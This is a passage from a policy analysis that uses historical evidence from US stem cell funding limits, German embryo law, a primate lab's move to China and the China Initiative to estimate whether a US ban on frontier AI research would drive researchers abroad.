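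Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years, against 21% of the comparison group. About 57% of the stem cell respondents, or 208 people, ran laboratories. The 13-point difference therefore represents about 27 people who were planning to move but might not have been if they had worked in another field.

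Those 27 are an upper estimate, and they cover much more than emigration. The question was about leaving an institution, so a move from Michigan to California counted, as did one between two universities in Boston. The respondents also included people who worked only on adult stem cells. In addition, people who say they intend to move may not do so. Levine asked how interested scientists would be in working in New Jersey if the state approved a proposed $380 million stem cell programme. The share who gave a score of at least seven out of ten rose from 11% without the programme to 65% with it, far more than were likely to move there.

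Job offers are somewhat firmer evidence, because an employer has to make them. Levine reported the offers in a separate article, *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), which California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes at length. In the 12 months before the survey, heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as those in other fields to have received a job offer, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12% had both a foreign and a domestic offer.

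The ratio of 5.3 rests on few people. If the same 208 laboratory heads answered the question, 12% of them is about 25. According to BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?*, the article itself included a warning that respondents had reported too few international offers for firm conclusions. Offers also depend on employers' demand, and universities everywhere were hiring in this new and fashionable field, so some of the gap would probably have existed without any restriction.

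Scientists who received job offers did not necessarily move, and many of the offers gave them a reason to stay in the country. California accounted for 34% of the offers to stem cell scientists, compared with 11% of the offers to scientists in other fields. Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush* presented California jobs as a major factor in keeping stem cell researchers in the United States, though it also reported critics' view that the state would have led in stem cell jobs even without Proposition 71.

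Levine also asked respondents what would matter most in a decision to move. Among laboratory heads, 37% chose the strength of the collaborator network at the new institution, and only 15% chose state funding for stem cell research. Among postdoctoral researchers and graduate students, the most common answer was the availability of tenure, at 35%. The eight options were all things that a state government might influence, so they left out family and climate, though a few respondents wrote in family matters.

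If collaborators matter this much, they can be a reason to stay or a reason to leave. A scientist who left the United States in 2005 left behind many colleagues who were still working on stem cells. Under a national AI ban, an AI researcher's colleagues in the country would have to stop their research too, which would remove one of the main professional reasons to stay.

Levine compared scientists in states with restrictive laws, such as limits on embryo research or cloning, with scientists elsewhere. After he adjusted for age, tenure and general differences between states, heads of stem cell laboratories in restrictive states rated their chance of leaving 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale. These state laws are closer to a ban than the federal funding rule was. But someone who left Louisiana for Massachusetts needed no visa and could keep the same federal grants, so the result probably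 overstates how readily people would leave a country.

The surveys excluded anyone who had emigrated or left the field before autumn 2005. About two thirds of the stem cell scientists and nearly three quarters of the comparison group didn't give usable replies, and those who were thinking about moving may have been more willing to answer a survey on the subject.

### Where scientists went when they moved

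Scientific papers list their authors' institutions, so publication records can show actual moves. An analysis of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, tracked scientists in the United States from 1998 to 2008. It counted a scientist as having moved if the city on their papers changed between the two years before a given date and the two years after. It compared human embryonic stem cell researchers, defined as scientists whose papers mentioned both stem cells and human embryos in their titles or abstracts, with life scientists who had no connection to stem cells.

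Until 2002, human embryonic stem cell researchers who moved were about as likely to go abroad as other life scientists who moved. Their share going abroad jumped in 2003, quickly fell back, and after 2005 was below the share for life scientists in general. The 2003 rise was not statistically significant in that comparison, although a narrower comparison with other stem cell researchers also showed a spike. A delay of about two years after the 2001 rule is plausible, since it takes time to find a post and move a laboratory. The rule may have caused a brief rise in moves abroad, but the rise could also have been due to chance.

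The shift towards California is clearer. Of the hESC researchers outside California who moved in 2003, about 5% went there. That share had risen to 12% by 2006, after voters passed Proposition 71, and then fell back to about 7%, the usual level for life scientists. Researchers already in California also became less likely to leave. Most of the state's money had not yet arrived, so scientists seem to have moved because the state had promised funding.

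The model includes only people who moved, so these percentages estimate where movers went, not how many scientists moved. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 50 might move in an ordinary year, five of them to another country. If a restriction raised the number of movers to 100, ten of them going abroad, emigration would double, but the share of movers going abroad would still be 10% and the model would show no effect. The model could also show an effect when emigration had not changed, if fewer people moved within the country.

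As the share of movers going abroad rose, the share going to California fell, and after 2004 both trends reversed. This fits the idea that California attracted people who would otherwise have emigrated, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The shares have to add up to 100%, so a rise in one tends to lower the others whatever the cause.

The method should also have made emigration look more common than it was, because the analysis classed people as hESC researchers from three years before they published on the subject. A scientist who moved to Britain in 2003 and published an hESC paper there in 2005 would count as one, but a colleague who stayed in Ohio and switched to mouse cells would not. The analysis still found only a brief and uncertain rise in emigration, which is moderately good evidence against a large exodus.

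### The effect on American research

Even if few people left, the rule could have slowed American research. Furman and colleagues estimated this effect with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar group not subject to the policy. They compared hESC research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Americans had pioneered both in 1998, and scientists considered them about equally important, but Bush's rule didn't apply to RNA interference. The techniques differ so much that a laboratory could not easily switch between the two fields.

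For each field they took a set of founding papers, 16 on hESCs and 51 on RNA interference, and counted how often later papers cited them each year. They treated each citation as a piece of follow-up research and assigned it to the United States or the rest of the world by the address of the paper's corresponding author. Leaving out the model's adjustments for the age of each paper and the calendar year, the calculation is roughly:

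US shortfall = 1 − (US growth ÷ foreign growth in hESC research) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth in RNA interference)

Suppose that follow-up research on RNA interference tripled both in the United States and abroad, while hESC research doubled abroad and grew by a fifth in the United States. The US shortfall would be 1 − (1.2 ÷ 2) ÷ (3 ÷ 3), or 40%, even though US hESC research grew. A shortfall means that it grew less than the comparison predicts.

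American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level over the whole period. The shortfall was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

The August rule can't be the main cause of the 2001 figure. Furman and colleagues estimate that projects took six months to a year to reach publication, so most papers from 2001 came from research that began before the rule. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election discouraged scientists, and they acknowledge that it could also explain some of the later shortfall. Pedersen's decision in spring 2001 fits this explanation.

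The choice of comparison field also affects the result. When the study used other stem cell research instead of RNA interference, the US shortfall was significant only in 2002 and 2003. The study's preferred comparison is RNA interference, because scientists who couldn't get money for human embryonic cells could switch to adult or animal cells, which would distort a comparison within stem cell research. That objection is fair, but such switching should have widened the gap between the two kinds of stem cell research, and the gap was narrower than the one with RNA interference. American stem cell research as a whole may have been declining relative to other countries, either because the rule affected neighbouring topics or because other countries were investing more. The shortfall in 2002 and 2003 is therefore the most secure finding, and the figure for the whole period is less certain.

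The recovery came mostly from the country's 25 leading research universities and from collaboration with foreign scientists. The shortfall at those universities averaged about 33%, compared with 46% at other American institutions, and they had almost fully recovered by the end of the period. They could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 that had about $50 million in support from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell below expectation in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers with only American authors fell the most. Collaboration let American scientists work with laboratories in countries such as Israel or Singapore that had access to newer lines, without anyone having to move.

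The other evidence suggests that any rise in emigration was much too small to explain the shortfall in papers. Most of the shortfall must have come from scientists who stayed and did less of this work, or who never took it up. Pedersen called the second group an "invisible brain drain". Many young researchers had told him that they picked less controversial topics because the field's future looked so uncertain.

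Some evidence, however, points against a general retreat. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, found 132 papers from 1998 to 2004 that used or derived hESCs. American output fell behind foreign output after 2002, but American institutions kept entering the field. Of the 74 institutions that published their first hESC paper in 2003 or 2004, 32 were in the United States, close to the country's share of all institutions in the field. But an institution can enter with a single small team, so this doesn't show how many individual researchers stayed away.

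### How companies responded

The rule didn't apply to research that companies paid for themselves, but shares in companies doing all kinds of stem cell research fell the next day, according to *Investors, researchers unsure as companies ponder stem cell future* (Elias, 2001). Some people in the industry were more hopeful and expected federal money to draw more scientists into the field.

Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, counted the new cell therapies that companies took into preclinical or clinical testing. Between 2002 and 2005, the number of projects started per year fell from 26 to 10 at American companies and rose from 5 to 24 at companies elsewhere. American companies were ahead again in 2006. Huang and Jong argue that companies in this industry depend on nearby university research for ideas and know-how, so a cut in public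 funding makes their own projects less attractive. Jong told Leiden University (2019) that companies consider the climate for public research funding when deciding where to invest.

This is the best evidence that a restriction can shift activity abroad without moving researchers, but it is weaker than it first appears. The data cover all cell therapies, including those that use adult cells, which the rule did not restrict. The number of projects started by American companies was highest relative to foreign companies in the year after the rule, and it fell behind only in 2005. The recovery in 2006 came when California was awarding its first small grants, too early for state money to have had much effect. The data also do not show that American companies relocated, since foreign companies may have started more projects of their own.

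Huang and Jong also found that 92% of the 52 American projects from 2001 to 2003 failed, compared with 85% of the 27 foreign ones. At the foreign rate, 44 American projects would have failed instead of 48. The difference is statistically significant in their regression, which adjusts for the type of project and company, but with so few projects the result is best treated as suggestive. Jong also cautions that it is hard to draw general conclusions from a single case.

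### How far the case applies to an AI ban

Like AI researchers today, hESC scientists worked in a new and exciting field, and many of them disagreed with the restriction. Foreign governments tried to attract them with money. Under these conditions, a restriction should cause a brain drain, but the evidence suggests only a small one. However, the rule differed from an AI ban in ways that mostly made it easier for scientists to stay.

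The most important difference from an AI ban is that the government withheld money but did not forbid the work. Pedersen still had a grant, and Harvard's scientists could turn to donors. American scientists could also use federal grants to study the lines used in most published research, including research abroad. Owen-Smith and McCormick found that only 19 of the 132 papers used or derived lines that the NIH had not approved. An AI ban would remove all these options. Germany, which made much embryo research a crime, is a closer parallel in this respect.

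Another difference is that frontier AI research takes place mainly in companies, while under 3% of the hESC researchers in the MEDLINE analysis worked for one. A professor who emigrates has to find a new university post and gives up tenure and perhaps half a salary, as Pedersen did, whereas a company can open an office abroad and transfer a whole team on full pay. That would also keep collaborators together, which laboratory heads in Levine's survey cared about more than state funding. But a company with most of its customers and investors in the United States might not want to continue banned research abroad, and the law could prohibit it from doing so.

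Scientists who disliked the federal policy could move to California, which was promising $3 billion in funding, without needing a visa or a new language. A federal ban on AI research would apply in every state, so researchers would not have this option. Some of the scientists who went to California would otherwise have stayed where they were and worked on adult or animal cells, and nothing in the data suggests that all of them would have gone abroad. We can't tell from this case how many would have changed topic and how many would have emigrated, which is the main thing we would want to know about a ban.

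How long researchers expect a restriction to last could also affect whether they leave. The stem cell rule was one president's policy, and supporters of the research could reasonably hope that the next president would reverse it, as Obama did after less than eight years. Waiting made sense for a scientist with some private money. A permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose would give researchers less reason to wait, at least if they expected it to last.

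Other differences, however, would make AI research harder to move abroad. Pedersen was able to start again in Cambridge with about £1 million, and stem cells are easy to ship. Frontier AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, so a researcher who emigrates can continue only by joining one of the few organisations that have them. Foreign collaboration, which helped American stem cell research recover, would be harder under a ban that also prohibited helping projects abroad. Such a ban would remove one way to continue without emigrating, but it would also stop researchers from contributing to a rival's work from home.

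The destination matters too, because the objection to an AI ban is mainly about China, and Pedersen went to Britain, a close ally. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* reports survey evidence that stem cell scientists tended to prefer countries with permissive policies, which supports the idea that restrictions influence where people want to work. China, a permissive country, appealed to scientists in the United States, but largely to members of the Chinese diaspora. AI researchers who leave the United States for China are also mostly of Chinese origin. If this pattern held under a ban, most other researchers who emigrated would probably go elsewhere.

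## Germany's criminal law on embryo research and a primate laboratory's move to China

American scientists who couldn't get federal money for new stem cell lines could look for a private donor. In Germany, using an embryo to make a line was a crime no matter who funded the work. It was also unclear whether scientists could go to prison under German law for joining research that was legal in another country.

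### The Embryo Protection Act and the Stem Cell Act

*The Embryo Protection Act* (1990) took effect in January 1991, before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells. Anyone who uses an embryo outside the body "for a purpose other than its preservation" faces up to three years in prison or a fine. Deriving a stem cell line destroys the embryo, so the Act prohibits it, whether the funding is public or private. Cloning an embryo, another possible source of stem cells, carries up to five years in prison.

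The Act did not cover the import of cells derived abroad. In 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle asked the German Research Foundation (DFG), which funds much of the country's university research, to support a project that needed such cells. *The German Stem Cell Act*, by the law professor Taupitz, reports that politicians asked the DFG to wait until parliament had decided what to allow. The Bundestag, the lower house, chose a strict licensing system over other members' proposals for a complete ban on imports or a fairly permissive licensing system.

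The Bundestag's *Stem Cell Act* (2002) prohibited importing or using embryonic stem cells except in approved research. Scientists could use only cell lines derived abroad before 1 January 2002 from embryos left over from fertility treatment. They also had to show that the project had important aims and could not be done with other cells. Anyone who imported or used the cells without approval faced up to three years in prison.

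The cut-off date fell six months before the law took effect, so that German demand could not cause anyone to destroy more embryos. This left German scientists with an ageing supply of stem cell lines. By October 2006 only about 22 of the original 80 or so cultures were still usable, according to the DFG's *Stammzellforschung in Deutschland* (2006). By then an international register listed about 150 lines, many of them newer and cleaner.

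### The risk of prosecution for work abroad

Taupitz writes that scientists who took part from Germany in deriving a stem cell line abroad committed an offence, even if derivation was legal there. A stricter provision applied to public officials, including university staff. The law was less clear about scientists who helped foreign colleagues use existing lines. The 2002 Act covered the "importation and utilization" of stem cells but did not specify where. Legal scholars, including Taupitz, increasingly took it to mean use in Germany, but nobody could be sure the courts would agree. Even on that reading, a German scientist who worked closely with a foreign partner might count as having committed the offence jointly.

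Critics of the DFG at the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk replied that the offence already applied only inside Germany. Taupitz's article mentions no prosecution. But the uncertainty discouraged collaboration. The DFG reported in 2006 that foreign scientists were increasingly refusing to work with German institutions or take guest posts in Germany, because they too might be liable. German scientists could not be sure that they could legally visit a foreign laboratory that used newer lines, or advise an international panel that discussed them. The DFG also expected them to miss out on many projects in a European Union programme with more than €50 million for hESC research.

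The DFG wanted parliament to abolish the cut-off date, remove the criminal penalty and apply the Act only within Germany. It did not press for permission to derive stem cell lines at home, since German scientists would have little need to do so if they could import new lines. The ban on derivation was therefore tolerable as long as other countries did the forbidden work and shared the results. An AI ban might likewise be more tolerable if it let researchers study models trained abroad, though this would do little for people whose job is to train frontier models.

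In April 2008 the Bundestag gave the DFG part of what it wanted, voting 346 to 228 to move the cut-off date to 1 May 2007. The bill (Bundestag, 2008) described this as a one-time adjustment to keep up with the science. The same vote limited the offence to importing cells and to using cells located in Germany. The consolidated *Stammzellgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2002) contains both provisions and the three-year maximum sentence. The Embryo Protection Act did not change, so anyone in Germany who helped derive a stem cell line abroad was still committing a crime.

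Most of this legal risk fell on people who collaborated from Germany or went abroad temporarily while keeping a German university post. Someone who resigned and emigrated permanently probably faced less. An AI ban that punished people who worked remotely for foreign laboratories but not those who emigrated would likewise make emigration the safer option.

### The effect on German stem cell research

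No study seems to have measured how many scientists left Germany because of these laws. The available evidence is about publications.

Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, counted the research papers up to 2006 that cited the first report of human embryonic stem cells. He compared each country's share of these papers with its share of the papers citing 50 prominent articles in molecular biology and genetics. Britain, Israel, Singapore, China and Australia had significantly more stem cell papers than expected from their share of the second group, while the United States, Japan, France and Switzerland had significantly fewer. Germany did not differ significantly in either direction, although Levine classed its policy as one of the more restrictive.

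The German laws may still have had an effect. Levine set a strict threshold for significance, so he could have missed a moderate shortfall. His count also included papers in related fields, which German law did not restrict. According to Taupitz, the DFG looked at publications on embryonic stem cells in 2006 and concluded that German researchers were virtually absent. Both findings could be right if German scientists followed the new field closely but worked on other cells.

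Later figures are more favourable to Germany. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) counted only experiments that used the cells themselves, and found that German output rose between 2007 and 2011. Only papers from Germany, the United States, Canada and Britain received more citations than the world average. The 2008 amendment may have helped, but world output almost quadrupled from one five-year period to the next, so Germany could have published more without increasing its share. The study came partly from the Robert Koch Institute, which approves this research in Germany.

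The DFG's publications provide some indirect evidence about emigration. Because it was arguing for a looser law, the DFG would have had good reason to mention scientists who had left the country. In its 2006 summary, it complained of isolation and of how few scientists applied for grants, but did not mention emigration. Taupitz reports that in its longer opinion the DFG said it knew of scientists who had avoided the field or withdrawn from it because they saw poor prospects and the work had a bad reputation in Germany. This suggests that scientists more often changed topic than emigrated, as was probably also true in the United States.

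But Germany had few of these scientists to lose, because the Embryo Protection Act was almost eight years old when Thomson's group isolated the cells. The ban mostly stopped a field from developing. A US ban on frontier AI would end the current work of thousands of people with valuable skills and foreign contacts. They would have more reason to move than German biologists who had never worked with embryonic stem cells.

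### Nikos Logothetis's move to Shanghai

The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis did leave Germany, and took much of his laboratory's expertise to China. He had been a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen since 1996, and studied the brains of monkeys there. He had pioneered a way to record the electrical activity of brain cells while scanning the whole brain with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

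In September 2014 an animal-rights group, SOKO Tierschutz, published film that an undercover caretaker had shot in the laboratory. The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging* (2021) reported that about 800 people gathered outside to demand an end to the experiments, and that Logothetis and his family received death threats. In spring 2015 he announced that he would stop using monkeys and work only with rodents. The University of Tübingen's *Solidarity with Neuroscientist Professor Nikos* (2015) reported that more than 2,000 scientists signed a statement of support within 48 hours.

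The law did not require Logothetis to stop. His employer, the Max Planck Society, said it would continue to fund primate research, and he gave a lack of institutional support as part of his reason, according to Research Professional News. Speaking of Research's *Open Letter Regarding the Max Planck Society's Actions* (2018) quotes an article in Science as reporting that investigators had found no serious breaches of animal care rules. Speaking of Research, which campaigns in favour of animal experiments, blamed the society for abandoning him.

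The prosecution came later, in early 2018, when prosecutors sought a penalty order against Logothetis and two of his staff for mistreating animals. Such an order imposes a punishment without a trial unless the accused objects, and Logothetis objected. Within a day of the news, the Max Planck Society announced that he would not carry out or direct animal experiments until the case was over, according to an article in Die Zeit quoted by the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. The court dropped the case that December.

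In January 2020 Logothetis announced that he was moving his research to China. Several colleagues and their families would go too, according to Speaking of Research's *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020). In *German Experimenter Dumps Ethics, Will Test on Live Monkey Brains in China*, an article for the animal-rights group PETA, Toliver called the move an attempt to "dodge public scrutiny".

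The timing suggests that the prosecution was not the main cause of the move. Logothetis gave up monkey research about three years before it began, and announced his departure about a year after it ended. The prosecution probably still contributed, because it led his employer to bar him from all animal experiments for most of 2018. Harassment and the loss of his employer's support seem to have mattered more. Regulation may also have played some part. Researchers quoted in Zimmer's *As Primate Research Drops in Europe, Overseas Options Appeal* blamed the decline of European primate research on regulation and rising costs as well as public disapproval. Logothetis was also probably near retirement age, since he had finished his first degree by 1977, and Shanghai may have offered him years of work that he could not have had in Tübingen.

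Logothetis gave a different explanation in a 2026 interview with a Chinese science newspaper. Asked for his main reason for moving, he said basic research was becoming harder in Europe and America while China was making it a priority (郑 (2026), in *科学无国界*). He had just received the Chinese government's highest award for foreign experts, so he may have been inclined to stress China's attractions over his troubles in Germany.

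Those attractions included a post as co-director of a new International Center for Primate Brain Research, alongside Mu-ming Poo, one of China's leading neuroscientists, and support from the city of Shanghai. With that support, his team built an upright MRI scanner that can run while electrodes record from an animal's brain. He told the newspaper that he had transferred the core technology from Germany, including special electrodes and a system for cancelling magnetic interference. Workshops at the Max Planck institute had developed them. He had also worked for 30 years with Bruker, the German company whose engineers helped to build the scanner.

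This is the kind of tacit knowledge that people worry about in AI. A count of emigrants would include only Logothetis and a few colleagues, possibly including Henry Evrard, a professor at the Shanghai centre who also lists a post in Tübingen. It would leave out the equipment designs and contacts they brought with them. The closest equivalent under an AI ban would be a Chinese company hiring a training team's head and best engineers and giving them a large cluster of chips.

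But the transfer took time, and the people who moved were not enough to run the centre. In January 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recruitment of Infrastructure Personnel at The International Center for Primate Brain Research* (2021) was still advertising for scientists, engineers and technicians. Logothetis was packing up the Tübingen laboratory that July, 18 months after his announcement. An AI team could start much sooner if its new employer already had a working cluster. His move also strengthened a field that China was already expanding, mostly through its own programmes, as The Economist notes.

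### Why one laboratory cannot give a rate

The Logothetis case shows that a research group can move to China after losing support at home, but not how often this happens. Other primate researchers stayed in Germany. Duke Science & Society's *The changing face of primate research* reports that Andreas Kreiter kept experimenting on macaques in Bremen through 16 years of hostility, including a death threat against his three-year-old child. Stefan Treue was still studying monkeys in Göttingen in 2021.

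If Germany had 20 comparable laboratories and one left, the estimated departure rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%. That range understates the uncertainty because it treats the 20 laboratories as a random sample. People write about Logothetis because he left, and a list of famous departures would make emigration look common in any field.

China's offers can also attract eminent neuroscientists from countries that have not banned their work. In November 2026, The Star's *Leading US brain scientist Doris Tsao joins Chinese university* reported that Tsao, an expert on visual perception, was leaving the University of California, Berkeley, to set up a laboratory at a Chinese research hub that does not open until 2028.

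## Scientists leaving the United States since 2018: the China Initiative and research funding cuts

Tsao is one of many scientists who have left American universities since 2018. No law forbade their research, but the federal government twice made scientific careers in the United States less secure for thousands of people at once. From 2018 to 2022 it investigated academics with ties to China, and in 2025 it began cancelling research grants on a large scale. The investigations mainly affected scientists of Chinese origin, who are also the most likely to move to China.

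### What the China Initiative was

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in autumn 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Jeff Sessions, then attorney general, argued that the threat extended beyond defence secrets to universities (Thorp, 2022, *The China Initiative must end*). The department brought 77 cases, according to an MIT Technology Review tally cited in *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). It openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022, *Caught in the Crossfire*). Most of these academics were of Chinese origin. The usual accusation was that they had failed to disclose links with Chinese institutions when applying for federal grants.

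The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* lists his case among several failed prosecutions. Scientists and civil rights groups condemned the initiative as ethnic profiling, and the department ended it on 23 February 2022. Thorp, who edits the Science journals, wrote that four years of investigation had produced little if any evidence of trade secrets passing to China.

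The NIH began its own inquiries in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 these had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and that 90% of the cases involved China. Some of the scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

Every topic stayed open to research, but doing that research became risky for one group of people, so this episode doesn't exactly fit any of the five kinds of research restriction.

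### Departures in the publication records

In a 2023 study in the journal PNAS, Xie and colleagues used the addresses on scientific papers to count departures from the United States. They counted authors with Chinese surnames who first published from the United States and later published only from another country. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Reverse Brain Drain*, a brief on the study, gives a total of 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%.

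The 2022 version of the paper breaks down the moves to China by field:

| Moves from the US to China | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 138 | 196 | 202 | 244 | 298 |
| Mathematics and physical science | 149 | 239 | 416 | 468 | 495 | 639 |
| Life science | 131 | 280 | 393 | 430 | 423 | 478 |
| Social sciences and others | 13 | 34 | 57 | 73 | 53 | 75 |
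| All fields | 370 | 691 | 1,062 | 1,173 | 1,215 | 1,490 |

The total grew by about 14% a year up to 2018 and by about 12% a year afterwards. Whether there were excess departures depends on how one extends the earlier trend. A straight line fitted to 2010–2018 predicts about 3,580 moves to China over the next three years, about 300 fewer than the actual 3,878. Continued growth at the earlier percentage rate would have produced about 4,260, about 380 more than the actual number.

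The differences between fields aren't clear evidence that the investigations drove scientists away either. The NIH inquiries affected life scientists most, yet the number of life scientists moving to China grew by only 22% between 2018 and 2021, compared with more than 50% in engineering and computer science and more than 50% in mathematics and physical science. In engineering and computer science, which includes AI, only about 20 more people moved in 2021 than would have if the earlier growth rate had continued.

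The Stanford brief's summary says departures to all countries "increased by 75%" after the initiative began. Chemistry World quotes the paper's supplement, which describes a departure rate 75% higher in the last three years. This probably compares averages, since the published total is consistent with about 1,400 departures a year up to 2018 and about 2,450 a year afterwards. But a steady rise would also make the later average higher. If departures had risen by the same number each year, from 900 to 2,621, the last three years would have averaged 62% more than the previous nine.

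The 2021 figure is also the least reliable, because the data stopped that December. Someone who published from Shanghai in the autumn and from Chicago the following spring would count as having left. Joint appointments in the two countries were also becoming rarer, and a professor who had lived in Beijing for years could count as a new departure after giving up an honorary title in the United States.

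The pandemic could have raised or lowered the number of recorded moves. China nearly closed its borders, which made moving harder, while hiring freezes at American universities left some young scientists with little choice but to leave. Some moves recorded in 2020 happened before the pandemic, because papers appear months or years after the work.

### How large a share left

Xie and colleagues don't report how many scientists of Chinese descent worked in the United States, so the share who left can only be estimated roughly, though they call the number who returned to China "very small" relative to the population. About 5,700 Chinese students earned American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and around 87% of such graduates have typically planned to stay. At those rates, twenty years of graduates would add about 100,000 people. Smaller earlier classes and graduates who stopped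 publishing would lower that total, but the surname method also counts Chinese Americans and people from Taiwan, which would raise it. If there were between 50,000 and 100,000 publishing scientists, then 2.6% to 5.2% left in 2021, and 1.8% to 3.5% went to China. The low estimate for China, 1.8%, is close to the 1.7% a year found among leading AI researchers of Chinese origin.

The number of scientists who could leave was also growing, which by itself raises the number of departures. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) found 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at American universities, a group that had grown by about 10% a year since 2000. If every field had grown that fast, the 900 departures of 2010 would have become about 2,570 by 2021 even if no one had become more likely to leave. That estimate is too high, because a list of current professors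 omits those who left or retired, and so exaggerates past growth. Still, growth in the number of people who could leave must explain a good part of the rise.

About half of these professors started after 2018, which the same paper takes as a sign that political tension drove out their older colleagues. But a group that grows by 10% a year doubles in about seven years, so half of its members would be recent arrivals even if no one had been driven out.

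There is stronger evidence that departing scientists changed where they went than that they left at a different rate. Departures to mainland China and Hong Kong roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, while departures to all other countries didn't quite double. China was spending heavily on research and offering returning scientists good salaries and laboratories. *Key Takeaways for "Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Problem"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that these incentives mattered more than patriotism or racial bias in America.

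Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at UCLA, may have had both motives. He announced in 2019 that he would return to China, where he became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. A widely shared Chinese article thanked Donald Trump for sending him home, but Zhu might well have accepted the post even without the China Initiative.

### What scientists said in surveys

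Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States (51% felt unsafe and 21% were unsure) and 61% had thought about leaving. Asia was a possible destination for 47%, and somewhere else, such as Europe or Canada, for 46%. Many had considered both.

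The sample probably exaggerates the alarm. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to Gang Chen's arrest, distributed the questionnaire through its members and 11 professional associations. Nobody knows how many people received it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people affected by the initiative were more likely to answer, and that respondents knew the survey's purpose. A smaller University of Michigan survey, with a known response rate of 32%, found that 32% of respondents had thought about moving to Asia and 26% to Canada, Europe, Australia or New Zealand. These shares are still large, but they suggest that how a survey recruits respondents can substantially change its results.

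Assistant professors were more likely than full professors to consider moving abroad, and less likely to consider giving up federal grants. Of all past and current grant holders, 45% had considered giving up federal grants. Engineers and computer scientists were more fearful than mathematicians and physical scientists and more willing to avoid federal grants, but no more likely to consider leaving the country.

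### The effect on scientists who stayed

Jia and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to measure how the NIH inquiries affected US research. They compared 35,140 life scientists who had written papers with collaborators in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with collaborators in other foreign countries. After 2018, scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected from the comparison group's trend, and their papers received about 10% fewer citations. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or on work with China, as one would expect if the inquiries caused it.

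Across 35,140 people, a 2% fall in papers equals the output of about 700 average members of the group. The fall in citations could mean that the work was worse or that others became less willing to cite it. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China began citing American research less after 2016, which could explain part of the fall.

Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, and several had changed their research topics because they no longer wanted to start projects with Chinese partners. Two had lost NIH funding for several years. In the publication data, scientists with Chinese collaborators became somewhat more likely to leave the country, but so few left that their departures barely affected the results on output.

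Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8% to 11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing, relative to other researchers there. These changes began around 2016, two years before the China Initiative, and affected even researchers with no professional ties to China. Flynn and colleagues therefore attribute them more to a hostile political climate than to any one policy. If so, a government could lose researchers' work while it was still debating a restriction, as the United States did with stem cells.

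The largest effect they found was on arrivals. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, and many chose other English-speaking countries instead. Those who did come were only 4% less likely to stay after graduating. For a class of 5,700, a 15% fall is about 850 students a year. That is several times the largest estimate of excess moves to China, about 300 over three years.

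### The funding cuts of 2025 and 2026

*Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) reports that early in 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled or froze nearly $3 billion in grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation, affecting around 3,800 projects. A new rule required the agencies to pay for multi-year grants up front, so the same budget covered fewer projects. The NIH made about 3,500 fewer new and competitive grants that year than its annual average over the previous decade. At the National Cancer Institute, the success rate for applicants fell from about one in 10 to one in 25. The administration also proposed cutting the NIH's budget by 39% and the National Science Foundation's by 55%, though courts and Congress blocked or reversed some of its plans.

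Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026), an excerpt from an analysis in Science, reports that 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology or health left federal jobs in 2025, or 14% of federal employees with such doctorates. The employment records don't show how many of them emigrated, although the headline calls the departures a "brain drain". Emigration figures would be useful because sudden job loss on this scale is the closest parallel in either episode to what a ban would do to the staff of frontier AI companies.

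In March 2025 the journal Nature polled scientists in the United States, and 75% of the more than 1,600 who answered were considering leaving (Hamilton, 2026, *After Trump's re-election, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K*). News coverage stressed younger scientists, noting that 803 of the 1,030 postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, or 78%, were considering it (Scoles, 2026, *U.S. scientists are being lured abroad*). The totals imply that about 70% of the other respondents were too, so the poll shows only a small difference by career stage. People who were already thinking about leaving had more reason to answer the poll.

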